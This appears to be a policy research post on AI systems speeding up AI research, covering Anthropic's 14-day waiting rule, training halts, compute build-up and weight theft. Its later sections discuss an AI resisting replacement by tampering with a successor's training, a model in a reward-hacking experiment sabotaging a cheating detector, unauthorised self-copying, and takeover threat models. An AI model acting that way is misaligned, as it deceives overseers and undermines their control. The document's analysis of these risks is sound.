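People still direct the research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That forecast relies heavily on the bottleneck finding, which is one of the least certain parts of the study.

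Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two kinds of limit conflict here, because keeping the methods secret slows their spread but also makes it harder for a government to judge whether training needs a limit.

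METR separately reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside review like this would also be useful during a halt on training, when the same research could continue with existing models.

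Some proposals take account of this. MIRI's draft treaty would ban such research. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limits on advanced AI, gives example caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running AI. One copy of the hypothetical model generating 100 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cap on running AI would allow 10 million copies. To limit the number to 30,000, a regulator would have to set that cap more than 300 times lower.

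Even well-behaved copies could be dangerous if the people who control them misuse them. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that a company could gain illegitimate power by controlling an AI workforce with more intellectual output than millions of top experts. Strong security would prevent theft of that workforce but not misuse by the company that owns it.

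### The waiting period

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company won't use copies of a new model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until two weeks after training it. Alignment, security and other safety research are exempt. The rule doesn't apply to older models, so Anthropic can keep using them to develop the next model.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without it, a new model could speed up work on the next one before people had studied the first.

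The effect depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it makes research s times as fast as the previous model did. During a wait of W days, research continues at the old speed, so the developer loses only part of that time:

extra time = W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait adds 2.8 days to the time needed to reach the next model. Once the wait is long enough for the developer to finish the next model with only the old one's help, extending it adds no more time. The table gives the total time to the next model, assuming the developer can use the previous model throughout.

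| Time without a wait | Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.25 times | 183 days | 192 days | 198 days |
| 45 days | 1.25 times | 48 days | 56 days | 56 days |
| 10 days | 10 times | 23 days | 64 days | 91 days |

Anthropic finished its three unreleased models at a pace of roughly one every 45 days, though they may not have helped to build each other. At that pace, the 14-day rule makes the cycle about 6% longer. With either of the longer waits, the developer finishes a new model's successor before the wait ends, so the new model never works on it and the cycle takes 25% longer.

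The wait has the largest effect when models do most of the research. A 14-day wait more than doubles a 10-day cycle, and a 90-day wait makes it ten times as long. If each generation needed the previous one's help, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however capable the models became. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow 26, which is very little protection against the runaway process that Amodei fears.

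These are upper estimates for today. A pretraining run takes weeks of computing, which faster researchers can't shorten much. A developer might also spend a new model's first two weeks testing it anyway, in which case the rule would have almost no effect.

Enforcement depends on some difficult distinctions. Better software for running experiments helps both safety and capability researchers, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which kind of research a project is. A company could also make a series of small updates, none of which seems to advance the frontier on its own. An embedded evaluator could catch obvious abuses but would still have to make many judgement calls.

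If an agency makes the decision and can extend the wait indefinitely, it could stop AI research at one company and not at another. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. To limit the agency's power, a law would need clear grounds for an extension and a right of appeal.

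The wait also depends on security, because someone who steals the new weights on the first day can use them for AI research at once, while the developer that obeys the rule has to wait.

### How each limit changes what rivals want

A halt to training could increase the incentive to steal existing model weights. At present, a stolen frontier model may be out of date within a year. Under a ten-year pause, the best model of 2027 could still be the best in 2036, and theft might be the only quick way for a lagging country to get a model as good.

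The incentive to steal existing models would be strongest if the halt also kept other developers from catching up. Open-weight developers are only months behind, so if a training limit let them match the best existing models, a thief would soon have little reason to risk stealing what anyone could download. On the other hand, a halt would give defenders a fixed list of models to protect and years to move them to better buildings and chips. A government planning a halt would therefore do well to improve security first.

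A second worry is that progress would build up during a halt on training and arrive all at once afterward. Suppose the supply of training chips doubles every year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After a three-year halt, a developer could train a model with 8 × 8 = 64 times as much effective compute as before. If copies of existing models doubled the speed of research on methods during the halt, the figure would be 8 × 64 = 512.

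After a halt on training, the danger of stored-up computing power is that developers would take a larger step from one model to the next. They would skip the models in between, whose smaller failures they could have learned from. The larger the step, the less the tests on old models would help them predict the new one. The stored-up computing power doesn't by itself produce a more dangerous model, since the developer would have reached the same level earlier without a halt.

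A government could make the jump in training compute after a halt less sudden by lifting the limit gradually. If it doubled the permitted compute every three months, for instance, a 64-fold increase would take 18 months. Demand for training chips might also fall during the halt, and inference-only chips would prevent much of the build-up. Better methods are harder to hold back, especially if 30,000 agents are looking for them. But those agents could also work on alignment during the halt, which is what its supporters mainly want the time for. Whether developers use copies to improve safety or to prepare much more capable models may matter more than how many chips they accumulate.

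A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take precautions. One that is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals, which is within Amodei's estimate, can spend six weeks on security and still be more than seven months ahead. But if a rival steals its best model, the developer could lose most of that lead at once.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses a comparison to explain why Anthropic refuses to stop alone. A company might think that AI development has an 80% chance of going well if it does the work itself, and only 60% if a rival does. The same numbers can also be used to estimate the value of security. If a delay would raise the company's own chance to 85%, the delay is worthwhile only if the risk of handing the lead to a rival stays below 20%, since 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. The risk from a six-week delay is probably well below 20% for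 a company with a secure nine-month lead, but it might not be after a theft.

The weak point is the 20-point gap between the company and its rival. Every developer tends to think it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them will stop. RogerDearnaley also guesses that American companies feel able to slow down now because they have made distillation harder for Chinese firms, which would fit the arithmetic.

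If copies of a model do a growing share of AI research, a rival that steals the weights also gains some of the developer's capacity to do research, limited by the number of chips it can run the copies on. Forethought notes that developers currently have to wait for more compute between model generations, which makes the race between them less intense. If AI research starts to produce large gains without new chips, those waits will get shorter and a theft will reduce a developer's lead by more.

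### Whether an AI system would want a successor

All these arguments assume that people decide whether to copy or to train. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers what an AI system would prefer. He argues that it would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, which might not share its goals and might be strong enough to override them. If it wanted more of its goals carried out, it could instead copy itself, since the copies would have the same weights and presumably the same goals.

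If Salib is right, a model is less likely to start recursive self-improvement on its own, and unauthorised copying is relatively more likely. Protecting a model's weights from the model itself would then matter more than limiting what it trains.

His argument applies only to a system that has lasting goals and cares what happens to them. Claude already helps to build its successors because people ask it to, and a model that simply does the task in front of it would have no reason to withhold help. A system that did care might also try to pass its goals on, for example while working on a successor's training data. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, a model sometimes tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. A system reluctant to be replaced could therefore tamper with the work instead of refusing to do it, and tampering would be harder to notice.

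Competition could also overcome a model's reluctance to build a successor. A model that declined would still face rivals from other companies, as a cautious developer does now, and its owner could give the job to a different model.

Copies of a model can't always rely on each other to cooperate. Copies that pursue the same change in the world can work together, but copies that each pursue a high score for themselves may compete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face both cooperated and competed. Their behavior shows that identical weights don't guarantee a common purpose, but it is weak evidence about systems with long-term plans, because these agents were only pursuing test scores.

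### Four combinations

Strong security gives a developer time but doesn't determine how the developer uses it, and a limit on training doesn't protect existing models. The main remaining danger depends on which of these measures is in place.

| Weights | New frontier training | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Limited | A few owners control very large numbers of copies, whose research may prepare a sudden jump when the limit ends |
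| Secure | Not limited | A developer trains a model that it can't control, possibly before outsiders know the model exists |
| Not secure | Limited | Thieves remove the safeguards from the best existing models, use them for years and may secretly train successors |
| Not secure | Not limited | Each more capable model soon reaches rivals and criminals, and no developer has a safe enough lead to slow down |
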